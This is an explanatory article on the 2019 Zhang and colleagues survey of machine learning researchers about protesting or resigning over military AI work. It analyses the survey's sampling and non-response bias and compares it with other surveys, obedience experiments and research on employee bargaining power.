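# Would machine learning researchers protest or resign over their employer's decisions? The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues

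## What did the survey ask, and whom?

In autumn 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang and five colleagues surveyed several hundred researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most of the questions were about the governance of AI, but a few were about what respondents would do if their organisation took up military or intelligence research that they opposed. In the best-known result, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

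Zhang and colleagues asked the question partly because of a recent protest at Google. CBS News' *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project* reported that more than 3,000 employees signed an open letter in 2018 urging the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon project that applied AI to drone imagery. The letter was weak evidence of what researchers elsewhere thought, and nobody had a good measure of how widely they shared the objection. The team also asked because it expected AI researchers to help set norms for their technology, as scientists had done for nuclear weapons and for the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer. AI researchers could do this, the team reasoned, because they understand the technology and can choose whom to work for.

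### Authors, publication and funding

When the paper came out, Zhang was at Cornell University. Markus Anderljung, Noemi Dreksler and Allan Dafoe were at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, which studies how governments and companies should handle AI. Dafoe had founded GovAI in 2018 inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz were at Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

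After the survey's fieldwork, two of the six took jobs close to its subject. Dafoe went to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Horowitz served as a US deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, according to Perry World House's *Michael C. Horowitz*. Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement* reports that while there he wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which some 58 countries had signed by late 2024.

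Zhang and colleagues posted a preprint on arXiv in May 2021. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version that August, with the full question wording in an appendix. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a five-page extended abstract by the same authors, appeared in the proceedings of IJCAI, an international AI conference. The abstract's military figures match those in the journal article.

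Four funders paid for the work: the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the Open Philanthropy Project (through a grant to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI), the CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars Program, and the Minerva Research Initiative of the US Department of Defense. Minerva supported university social science on topics that the department chose, according to a call for proposals posted by Duke University. Through Minerva, the department helped pay for a survey that measured how many researchers would refuse to work on its weapons. The department had shut the programme entirely by April 2025, according to Evans (2025), who lost three defence-funded projects in the cuts. The authors declared no competing interests.

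### The sample

To find people who were clearly active in the field, Zhang's team listed researchers who had published at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Much of machine learning's important work appears at conferences, and these were the two largest general ones. The choice also matched a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which asked researchers when machines would outperform humans. Most people on the 2019 list had a paper at one of the two conferences in 2018. The rest had 2015 papers and had answered the 2016 survey, and the team contacted them again to see whether their views had changed.

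The team emailed 3,030 people and collected answers between 16 September and 13 October 2019. At least part of the survey was completed by 524 people, a response rate of 17%. The median completion time was 17.4 minutes. One in ten respondents won a $250 gift card by lottery, an average of $25 per respondent.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used other questions from the same survey and describes the sample differently. It lists 2,652 authors of 2018 papers and 352 people from the 2016 survey, for a total of 3,004. It reports a response rate of 20%, based on 524 responses from the 2018 authors alone, and another 84 responses from the 2016 group. It also discloses that, because of a technical error, some people received a survey with questions missing. The team sent out a corrected version, which respondents completed between 10 and 14 March 2020. The two accounts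 of the sample don't quite match, but the difference matters little because on either count roughly four in five of the people invited did not reply.

To compare the people who answered with those who did not, Zhang and colleagues looked up public information on every respondent and on 446 randomly chosen nonrespondents. The table below shows part of the comparison they published. The h-index in the fourth row measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. Someone with an h-index of 15 has 15 papers with at least 15 citations each.

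| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Current PhD students | 33% | 20% |
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Men | 91% | 89% |
| Work in North America | 54% | 59% |
| Work in Europe | 33% | 28% |
| Work in Asia | 12% | 12% |

When Zhang and colleagues put all the characteristics into one regression, respondents still had significantly lower h-indexes than non-respondents and were significantly more likely to work in academia. The higher share of PhD students among respondents was no longer significant, presumably because students have short publication records and are based at universities. Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias". That is fair with respect to careers, but comparing CVs cannot show whether the two groups had different opinions about weapons.

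The two workplace rows overlap because the team counted anyone with both a university post and a company job in each row. The shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were in both groups. The rows also imply that no more than 20% worked wholly outside academia. A third of the respondents were still students, and for many, "your organization" would have meant a university rather than a company such as Google or OpenAI. The authors warned that the sample may underweight product-focused researchers in industry and may lean towards theory over applied work.

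Respondents lived in 27 countries, but most were in the United States or Western Europe. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports these locations from the same survey's questions on migration.

The team pre-registered the analysis by filing a plan for it in a public archive, the Open Science Framework, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for striking comparisons. They did not release the individual answers because they had promised respondents privacy, and in a group this small, a country, an employer type and a citation count could be enough to identify someone. The appendix gives breakdowns by demographic group, but outsiders cannot analyze the data themselves, for example to see how people who worked only in industry answered the question about resigning.

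### Trust, safety and publication

Most of the governance questions were not about respondents' employers. Respondents who did their research in the United States rated their trust in the US military at 0.73 on average, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), while the American public had given it 1.56 in a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults. The gap is wide, though the researchers' figure rests on only 56 answers, because each person rated five organisations picked at random, and the 2018 survey worded its question somewhat differently. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, at 1.74 to 1.06. The team described AI safety as work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and 68% of respondents wanted it to have more priority. The 2016 survey had found 49%, but it used a different definition, so it's hard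 to say how much opinion shifted. And 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, in which the lead and senior authors would spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing work that might do harm, with a real possibility of holding parts back.

### The military questions

The team asked about three applications of AI: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance technologies for intelligence agencies, and military logistics algorithms for storing and transporting supplies. Each respondent saw two of the three, chosen at random and shown in random order. So only about two-thirds of the sample, or roughly 350 people if everyone reached these questions, would have seen the one on weapons.

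For each application, respondents first said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on it. "Their country" meant the one where they did most of their research, whatever their nationality, and the application's user was always that country's military or intelligence services. A Chinese citizen at a laboratory in Toronto, for example, would have read a question about the Canadian armed forces. They answered on a five-point scale from "strongly support" (scored 2) through "neither support nor oppose" (0) to "strongly oppose" (−2), or chose "I don't know".

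Each question came with a one-sentence explanation. The explanation for surveillance mentioned that agencies could use AI to analyse more images, video, sound and text. For logistics, it mentioned the storage, purchase and transport of "weapons and food". For lethal autonomous weapons, it defined them as systems that a person switches on and that can then pick targets and fire "on their own". This definition is broad because it doesn't specify whether the weapon attacks or defends, or what it shoots at. A gun that automatically fires on incoming missiles arguably fits it as well as a drone that hunts people, so two respondents could have had quite different machines in mind.

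The second step applied only to opponents, the respondents who had answered "somewhat oppose" or "strongly oppose". The team asked them to suppose that their own organisation had decided to research the application for the same military or intelligence agencies, and then put the question: "Which, if any, of the following actions would you take?" Respondents could choose as many as they liked from this list:

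- nothing
- actively avoid working on the project
- raise their concern with a superior who had a part in the decision
- sign a petition against it
- join a public protest
- speak out anonymously, in the media or online
- speak out publicly, in the media or online
- resign or threaten to resign
- other, with a box for a short text

Everyone who supported the work, had no view either way or didn't know skipped this step.

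The first step concerns what other researchers in the country should be free to do without objection, while the second concerns the respondent's own workplace after the employer has made a decision the respondent opposes. The scenario doesn't specify how large the project is, whether the respondent would have to work on it, or how easily they could find another job. The most drastic option combines resigning with threatening to resign, although people who resign give up a salary and those who only threaten to may give up nothing.

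The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. The appendix lists the questions in the order respondents saw them, unless it notes otherwise. Near the start, each respondent rated the importance of five issues drawn at random from a list of thirteen, which included developing treaties "to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons". About two in five respondents would have read that phrase before giving their opinion of such weapons, which may have nudged a few towards opposition. Project Maven came up only after the military questions. Respondents then read that some Google employees had voiced ethical concerns and that the company had decided not to renew its contract, and said whether they supported that decision. Many must have remembered the protest anyway, but they had not yet read about it in the survey when they said what they would do themselves.

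## How many said they would protest or resign, and over what?

Respondents' answers depended heavily on what the AI was for. For lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign. The share was about 11% for surveillance and about 2.5% for military logistics.

### Opposition to the work

Of the 306 people whom Zhang and colleagues asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58% strongly opposed researchers in their country working on them and another 16% somewhat opposed it. Twenty-two people supported the work, two of them strongly. For surveillance, 20% strongly opposed the work, 21% somewhat opposed it and 28% supported it. For logistics, 6% strongly opposed the work, 8% somewhat opposed it and 44% supported it. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the mean was −1.30 for weapons, −0.27 for surveillance and 0.46 for logistics.

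Respondents opposed weapons work most, but their ratings of thirteen governance issues don't suggest that autonomous weapons worried them most. They rated treaties against the misuse of such weapons 2.47 out of 3 for importance, slightly below protecting privacy and civil liberties from AI surveillance, at 2.53. Yet they were far more tolerant of colleagues who built surveillance tools for intelligence agencies. Perhaps they thought surveillance could be acceptable if done well, but a machine that picks its own human targets could not. The survey has no question that would test this.

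Views on weapons varied with where respondents took their first degree, with a mean of −1.46 for Europe, −1.24 for the United States and −0.89 for China. The China group had only 41 people, so its mean could easily be off by nearly 0.4 in either direction. Its gap with Europe is too wide to put down to chance, but chance could explain its gap with the United States. Few respondents did their research in China, so many in the China group were presumably judging work for the American military rather than the Chinese military.

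Researchers in academia and industry opposed weapons work almost equally, with mean ratings of −1.31 and −1.29. The comparison matters because four-fifths of the sample held university posts, and industry researchers might have been more relaxed about defence work. On surveillance, industry researchers were, if anything, more opposed than academics (−0.54 against −0.19). But Zhang and colleagues published these breakdowns only for opinions, not for intended actions, so it's unclear whether industry researchers were as ready to resign as academics.

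### What opponents said they would do

The survey asked only opponents of an application about their own organisation, so each action has two percentages, the share of opponents who chose it and the share of everyone who rated that application. The second is always lower, and it is much lower for logistics because so few people opposed that work.

| Action | Weapons: opponents (225) | Weapons: everyone asked (306) | Surveillance: opponents (115) | Surveillance: everyone asked (289) | Logistics: opponents (40) | Logistics: everyone asked (281) |
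|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 75% | 55% | 74% | 29% | 72% | 10% |
| Raise concern with a superior | 69% | 51% | 72% | 29% | 62% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 45% | 62% | 25% | 52% | 7% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 29% | 34% | 13% | 22% | 3% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 25% | 33% | 13% | 25% | 4% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 25% | 36% | 14% | 22% | 3% |
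| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% | 27% | 11% | 18% | 2% |
| Nothing | 1% | – | 3% | – | 7% | – |

The counts of opponents for weapons and surveillance are slightly lower than the 226 and 118 in the opinion question, presumably because a few people skipped the follow-up. The columns add up to far more than 100% because people could choose several actions. Opponents of weapons work chose about three and a half actions on average, and only two of the 225 said they would do nothing.

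For all three applications, the most popular choices were avoiding the project, telling a superior and signing a petition, none of which requires quitting or going to the press. The share of opponents who would avoid the project was about the same for each application, but the share who would resign or threaten to resign varied widely. It was 42% for weapons, 18% for logistics and 27% for the third application.

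Weapons were also the only case in which resigning was not the least popular response. Slightly more opponents chose it than a public protest, and clearly more chose it than speaking out publicly, such as to a journalist. This is probably because the option included threatening to resign, which a person can do in private and later take back. The answers don't separate threats from resignations, so the number who meant they would actually leave could be anything from a handful to nearly all of them.

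### Where the 31% comes from

Of the 225 opponents of weapons work who reached the follow-up question, 42% (about 95 people) chose "resign or threaten to resign". That is 31% of the 306 respondents who had rated weapons work. The percentage excludes the rest of the survey's 524 respondents because they gave no opinion on weapons.

According to the appendix, 42% of all 225 opponents would resign or threaten to. The journal article is easy to misread on this point, because Zhang and colleagues wrote that 75% of opponents would avoid the work and that 42% of "those respondents" would resign or threaten to. Taking this as 42% of the 75% would wrongly lower the final figure to about 23%.

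The 31% has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 26% to 36%, which is 1.96 standard errors either way. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the proportion and n is the number of people. Here that is the square root of 0.31 × 0.69/306, or about 2.6 percentage points.

This interval covers only sampling error, the chance variation in who ended up in the group. It does not account for non-response bias, which arises if people who ignored the invitation have different views from those who answered. If, hypothetically, 20% of the non-respondents would have said they would resign or threaten to, then with a response rate of 17%, the figure for everyone invited would be about 22%, well outside the interval.

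The calculation also treats everyone who didn't oppose weapons work as unwilling to resign, although the team never asked them. This is surely right for the 22 supporters. Another 55 people had no view or didn't know, and some of them might object to their own university department building such weapons even if they didn't mind a defence laboratory doing so. Still, if one in five of the 55 would have resigned or threatened to, the figure would rise only to about 35%, so this is a smaller concern than non-response.

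### The same sum for surveillance and logistics

Of the 289 people who rated surveillance, 115 opposed it, and 31 of those opponents (27%) said they would resign or threaten to, which is 11% of everyone who rated it. Of the 281 who rated logistics, 40 opposed it, and seven of them said the same, which is 2% of everyone who rated it. The approximate 95% intervals for these shares of all raters are 7% to 14% for surveillance and 1% to 5% for logistics, and neither is close to the interval for weapons.

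The figure falls because fewer people are opposed (74% for weapons, 41% for surveillance and 14% for logistics) and because those who are opposed are less ready to resign. The drop in opposition has the larger effect. Between weapons and logistics, opposition falls by a factor of about five, while opponents' readiness to resign falls by a factor of a little over two. The second factor is also less certain, because it depends on only seven people out of 40. The drop in readiness between weapons and surveillance is based on larger groups and is hard to explain by chance.

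The 31% applies to autonomous weapons, so it would be wrong to quote it as the share of researchers who would leave over "military AI" in general. Much of what armed forces buy is closer to logistics than to a weapon that chooses its own targets. The survey implies that in a laboratory of 1,000 similar researchers, about 25 would say they would resign or threaten to resign over a supply-planning project, compared with about 310 over autonomous weapons. Many projects fall between the two, such as software that suggests targets to a human officer, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask about those.

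### Opinion on Project Maven

Project Maven was one such project, since some Google employees feared that the military would use its analysis of drone imagery for targeting. Of the 453 people Zhang and colleagues asked about Google's decision not to renew the contract, 59% supported it (38% strongly and 21% somewhat), 9% opposed it, and 23% had no view.

In the team's regression, each extra point of support for autonomous weapons research went with about half a point less support for Google's withdrawal from Maven, measured on the same scale. The predicted score on the Maven question was about 1.3 for someone strongly opposed to the research and about 0.4 for someone neutral about it, so even neutral respondents leaned slightly towards Google's decision.

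The Maven answers are some evidence that the objection extended beyond fully autonomous weapons. They are weak evidence of how respondents would act, because approving of a decision that another company has already made requires nothing of the respondent. The question's wording may also have raised approval slightly, since it gave no argument for keeping the contract.

### What industry staff told CSET

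A few months later, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asked people in industry a similar question. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020, and 160 (4%) responded. More than three-fifths of the respondents worked at companies with over 10,000 employees.

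These people were much less hostile to the Pentagon than one might expect from the 31%. When asked in general terms about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Aiken and colleagues then described a randomly varied contract that the respondent's company was considering bidding for. Some read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief, some about the department's back-office work, and some about augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle.

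Aiken and colleagues took their list of possible actions from Zhang's questionnaire and added two supportive ones, asking to join the project and speaking out in favour of the bid. They put the list to everyone instead of only to opponents. Among the 118 participants, 36% would express interest in joining, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid the project. The least chosen actions were resigning or threatening to resign, joining a public protest and speaking out publicly.

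This differs from Zhang's result, but the two surveys need not conflict, because they described different work at different stages of the decision. The most military of CSET's contracts was for a headset worn by a soldier, who would still decide when to shoot, and 72 of the 118 people read about disaster relief or office work. Logistics is a fairer match in Zhang's survey, and resigning also came last there. In Zhang's scenario the organisation had already decided to do the research, while in CSET's the company was only considering a bid, and people have little reason to resign over a contract the company may never win.

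The surveys also sampled different people. Most of Zhang's respondents had university posts, and many worked outside the United States. In CSET's survey, 63% of respondents worked for a company that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015, so another one would hardly have surprised them. Some also said that concerns about the Pentagon had influenced their past choice of employer. If the strongest objectors had already avoided such companies, a survey of the remaining staff would find fewer people ready to resign.

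The surveys agree that the application matters. In CSET's experiment, 86% were willing to work on the American disaster-relief project and 42% on the American battlefield project. The most common response to the battlefield contracts was to avoid the project, which was also the most common choice among opponents in Zhang's survey. But only 46 people read about a battlefield contract, too few for a useful estimate of how many would resign over one. Also, 96% of those invited did not reply, and Aiken and colleagues called the results a first step.

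Only 17% of respondents said they always knew who funded the projects they worked on, whereas both sets of scenarios involved employees who knew who a project was for. A researcher who would object to a military customer may not learn that there is one until the work is well under way, or at all.

### Other surveys, and the lack of a repeat

RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,178 software engineers and other technical staff in 2021 about how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI. According to a comparison by CSET, most were comfortable with a wide range of uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. CSET puts the survey's response rate at 1.1%, and the answers measure attitudes, which are weak evidence of who would resign.

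A search in December 2026 found no survey that repeated Zhang's question about resigning, and none from 2025 or 2026 that asked AI researchers or AI company staff about military work. The recent surveys it found covered other groups. For example, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) surveyed national security professionals about the risks of advanced AI.

Two polls of the American public came out during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let its model be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% of the 1,976 adults polled by Morning Consult in February 2026 wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Morning Consult polled another 2,200 adults in March for ARI's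 *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The public's unease about such weapons resembles what Zhang and colleagues found among researchers, but polls of ordinary adults can't show whether researchers in 2026 would still say they would resign, so the 2019 answers remain the best available evidence on that question.

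## Do people who say they would resign do so?

Most people who say they would resign probably would not, at least if each had to decide alone, but no study appears to have measured this for AI researchers. Zhang and colleagues asked people what they would do but did not track what they went on to do. Any estimate of how many would follow through therefore has to rely on research on other groups, most of which finds a wide gap between what people say and what they do. But in a 2019 British survey, one in six people working in AI said they had already left a company over a product they thought might be harmful.

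### What a tick in the box could mean

The option covered threatening to resign as well as resigning, so far fewer than 31% could leave even if every respondent meant what they said. A researcher who threatened to resign, then stayed because the employer dropped the project, would have done what they said they would.

Respondents also couldn't say in what order they would take the actions they chose. Opponents of weapons work ticked several actions on average. Many who ticked the box for resigning may have pictured asking for other work first, then complaining to a superior, and leaving only if that failed, while others who ticked it may have pictured leaving in the first week.

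The team had promised privacy, so respondents had little reason to show off, but ticking the resignation box didn't commit them to anything. They do seem to have given the question some thought rather than ticking whatever sounded principled. Of the weapons opponents, 58% left the resignation box empty, and the share who ticked it fell to 18% for logistics.

Each respondent had to imagine the consequences of resigning, such as how much pay they would lose, how soon they could find another job, and whether colleagues would leave too. Visas would also matter for many, because people whose right to live in a country depends on their job may have to move abroad if they resign. Zhang and colleagues found that 54% of respondents worked in North America but only 27% had taken their first degree there, which suggests that at least half of the North American group had studied elsewhere first.

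The word "job" also fits poorly for the third of respondents who were doctoral students, for whom resigning might mean giving up a degree. Professors largely choose their own research and could stay out of a weapons project in another department without leaving. Because the sample includes so many academics and there is no separate figure for industry, the 31% is an unreliable guide to the staff of an AI company, where managers can assign people to a project.

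The survey is also a poor guide to other disputes inside AI companies. Zhang and colleagues did not ask what people would do if their employer released a model they considered dangerous, or cut its safety research. Most respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority, but that is a much weaker commitment than giving up a salary for it. The share who said they would resign or threaten to do so ranged from 2% to 31% across three applications, so it is hard to predict for a different kind of decision.

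### The people who did not answer

About 83% of those invited did not reply. To see how much non-response bias could matter, let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents who would tick the resignation box, and q the unknown share of non-respondents who would. The share among everyone invited is then

rp + (1 − r)q

With r = 0.173 and p = 0.31, the first term is about 0.05. If no non-respondent would have ticked the box, the overall share falls to about 5%. If all of them would have, it rises to about 88%. (The sum applies the 31% to all 524 respondents, which is reasonable because chance decided who saw the weapons question.)

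Neither extreme is believable. The lower one is correct only if none of the about 2,500 researchers who didn't respond would even threaten to resign, although they published at the same conferences as the respondents and had similar jobs. The upper one is correct only if all of them would threaten to resign, including any who support such weapons.

More moderate assumptions still change the figure a lot. The overall share would be about 18% if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to tick the box, and about 44% if they were one and a half times as likely.

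The lower of these seems more likely to be right, because people who care about the ethics of AI had more reason to finish a long survey that was partly about it. The difference may not be large, though. The survey also covered unrelated topics and offered a prize draw, so many who ignored it were probably just busy. Zhang and colleagues defended their sample by pointing out that it had more respondents, a higher response rate and wider global coverage than the other surveys of AI researchers they had reviewed. That is a fair point about the survey's quality, but it doesn't show what the 83% who didn't respond think.

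### An experiment on predicting and refusing

Psychologists have compared what people predict they would do in a situation with what similar people do when they are in it. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017) randomly split 600 students at the University of Palermo into six groups of 100. In the basic version, a researcher told each student that he planned to keep volunteers in sensory deprivation for 72 hours. He said that people in his previous study had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations after only 24 hours, and that he had stopped some of them from leaving. He then told the student to write an enthusiastic message to recruit volunteers, using words such as "exciting" and leaving out the dangers.

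The other groups faced variations on this scene, except for one group that only read a description of it and said how they would react.

| Situation | Refused to write the message |
|---|---|
| Read a description and predicted their own reaction | 86% (said they would) |
| Two other students refused in the same room | 76% |
| Agreeing also meant attending a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Had just refused a professor's request to give false testimony | 42% |
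| Heard that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| Faced the researcher alone | 21% |

The two students who refused in the room were actors. Because students were assigned to groups at random, about 86% of those who faced the researcher alone would presumably have predicted that they'd refuse too. Only 21% refused. So at most about 24% (21 in 86) of those who would have predicted refusing did so, and fewer if some of those who refused would have predicted that they'd obey.

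The gap between prediction and behaviour was just as wide in the earlier Dutch experiment that Bocchiaro and Zimbardo used as their model. Of 149 students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported the researcher to a higher authority. Of 138 others who only predicted what they would do, 4% thought they would obey.

Some of the gap may come from the method. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo caution that asking "What would you do?" can suggest that something is wrong. They also caution that students in the room may have seen the message as a favour to a pleasant man. Zhang's respondents had a similar hint, since they had just said they opposed the work.

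It is debatable how well this applies to well-paid specialists. The students gave up almost nothing by refusing, since they already had their €4 and could keep it. A researcher who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps shares, which should make following through less likely. On the other hand, the students had a few minutes alone with an authority figure, while a researcher would have weeks to think and friends to consult, and may have formed a view on autonomous weapons years before. Nearly every student in Palermo predicted that they would behave decently, whereas fewer than a third of Zhang's respondents chose resigning from a list with many less drastic options, so those who did may have been more serious about it. Some of them could also afford to lose a few months' pay. Even so, the financial loss from resigning is probably the biggest difference, so 24% looks more like an upper limit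 than a middle estimate for researchers who have to act alone.

A better method would be to question employees before a scandal and see who acts when it breaks. In *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, a review of how researchers study whistleblowing, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) wrote that they knew of no study that had measured people before it was clear who would blow the whistle.

### From sympathy to protest

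Many people who support a protest's cause don't take part. In a 1987 study of the Dutch peace movement, Klandermans and Oegema found that 74% of the people they sampled opposed the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands, but only 4% went to a large demonstration against it.

The Dutch figures compare an opinion with an action, so they can't show what share of people followed through on an intention to protest. Many people who disliked the missiles never meant to demonstrate. The study is more useful for its four reasons why people stayed at home: they did not sympathise with the movement, no one had tried to mobilise them, they lacked the motivation, or something prevented them from going.

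Before resigning over a project, a researcher has to know about it, object to it, think leaving is worth the sacrifice, and be able to leave. People who said in the survey by Zhang and colleagues that they would resign objected to the project and expected to think leaving was worth it. They learned about the project from the question, but most of the industry staff in CSET's survey did not always know who funded their work. Respondents also had to imagine whether obstacles such as mortgages and visas would keep them from leaving.

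Whether people resign also depends on what they expect their colleagues to do. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, explains that people who expect few others to join a protest lose the motivation to join it themselves, which helps make their expectation come true. Employees may also be tempted to let others resign, because if enough colleagues do and the company gives up the project, those who stayed get the same result and keep their salaries.

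This reasoning applies less strictly to resigning than to demonstrating. Klandermans notes that people also protest to express their views or because they identify with a group. A researcher who resigns to avoid helping build a weapon achieves that goal even if nobody else resigns. A researcher who wants to stop the weapon from being built has more reason to wait and see what others do.

The gap between what people say they would do and what they do is probably also larger for more demanding actions. Klandermans cites surveys in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, in which 25–26% of people had signed a petition in the past year and 6–7% had joined a lawful demonstration, or about four signers for every demonstrator. Among the weapons opponents in Zhang's survey, 61% said they would sign a petition and 40% said they would join a public protest, a ratio of only three to two. The comparison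 is loose because the European figures cover ordinary adults and every sort of cause, but it suggests that people overestimate their readiness to demonstrate more than their readiness to sign a petition, and resigning is more demanding than either.

### Tech workers who said they had left

The best evidence on the other side is a survey by Doteveryone, a British think tank that promoted responsible technology. The polling company Ipsos MORI questioned 1,010 UK technology workers online in February and March 2019 for the report, *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019). It asked whether they had seen decisions at work about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society, and what they had done about it.

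Of all the workers, 28% (287 people) had seen such a decision, and 18% of those (53 people, or 5% of the whole sample) had left their company as a result. Among people working in AI, 59% had seen such a decision and 27% of those had left, which is 16% of everyone in AI.

So leaving a technology company on principle was not extremely rare, even before the large public disputes of recent years. The 27% matches the share of surveillance opponents in Zhang's survey who said they would resign or threaten to. This doesn't show that all of them would follow through, because the two surveys asked different people about different things. The British respondents' worries included addictive products, poor testing and job losses from automation, and probably few involved weapons.

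The AI figure is also uncertain, because Miller and Coldicutt don't state how many of the 1,010 people surveyed worked in AI. Only 53 people in the whole survey had left a job for this reason, so the AI group can't have had more than about 330 members and probably had far fewer. If it had 100, the 95% interval around the 16% would be roughly 9% to 23%.

Respondents described their own past, and nobody checked their accounts. People often leave jobs for several reasons, and someone who left for better pay may later remember it mainly as a matter of principle. The survey may also have undercounted resignations on principle, since it covered people who still worked in technology and would have missed anyone who had quit the field in disgust.

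Both surveys also covered actions milder than resigning. Among British workers who had seen a potentially harmful decision, 47% had told a manager or the human resources department, and 10% had done nothing. Among the weapons opponents in Zhang's survey, 69% said they would tell a superior and only 1% said they would do nothing. One would expect more people to speak up about weapons than about an addictive app, because weapons are a graver matter. But some of the difference is probably because people often do less than they say they would, even when the action is as small as talking to their boss.

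Another, less cynical explanation for low follow-through is that employers often resolve workers' concerns, so they have no need to resign. In the British survey, 79% of workers who had reported a concern said it was resolved satisfactorily, as did 93% of those in AI. This seems somewhat inconsistent with 27% of the concerned AI workers leaving, but those who left may not have reported anything, or may have been thinking of a different occasion.

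### An illustration with 1,000 researchers

If a company with 1,000 researchers decided to work on autonomous weapons, and they answered as Zhang's respondents did, 310 would say they would resign or threaten to. The table below shows how many would leave, not just threaten to, at three assumed rates of follow-through. The second row uses the 18% from the earlier calculation, which assumed that non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to choose that answer.

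| Stated intention | 5% follow through | 25% follow through | 50% follow through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (310 people) | 16 leave | 78 leave | 155 leave |
| 18% (180 people) | 9 leave | 45 leave | 90 leave |

The rates are assumptions, and the true rate could fall outside their range. The middle rate is close to the highest that is consistent with the Palermo experiment for people who act alone. For researchers with a salary to lose, a rate of 5% to 25% seems more likely, which would mean about 16 to 78 departures if the 31% figure is right.

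People who say they would resign could be much more likely to do so if others left with them. In Palermo, refusals rose from 21% to 76% when two others in the same room refused, but news of an absent student's refusal made no clear difference. If resignations work the same way, seeing two teammates resign could have a much larger effect than reading about a walkout at another company. Of the same 310 researchers, a dozen might then leave at one company and well over a hundred at another, depending on who resigned first.

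## When can employees change a company's decision?

Employees can change a decision when refusing them would hurt the company more than giving in. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, uses a definition from research on labour relations, in which bargaining power is one side's ability to impose losses on the other if they fail to agree, and to avoid or bear its own. When a researcher resigns, the employer loses time, expertise and perhaps good publicity, but the researcher also gives up a salary.

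Belfield also drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 distinguished "exit", leaving an organisation, from "voice", trying to change it from within. Of the actions listed in Zhang and colleagues' survey, signing a petition is voice and resigning is exit. A threat to resign is voice backed by the possibility of exit, and it works only if the employer believes it.

### Five sources of bargaining power

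Belfield applied five factors to AI staff: the company's product, the structure of bargaining, the company's dependence on skilled people, the labour market, and employees' commitment to collective action. In early 2020, all of these except the structure of bargaining seemed to favour staff. The survey by Zhang and colleagues provides evidence only about commitment, so most of the question would remain unanswered even if its 31% figure were accurate.

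The product matters because online services need constant maintenance, and a company can't stockpile them before a strike. Companies that sell to the public also have more to fear from bad press than those with a few large clients. That was still true in early 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful" purposes. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Because customers protested too, it's hard to say how much the staff contributed.

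The state of unions, contracts and employment law favoured employers in 2020 and mostly still does. Only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, according to official figures cited in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that Google later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Organisers also risk their jobs. In the In These Times article *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, Hossam Nasr said Microsoft dismissed him the day after he held a campus vigil for people killed in Gaza. In Britain, however, a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google now lets the Prospect union recruit at its UK offices as a result, Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

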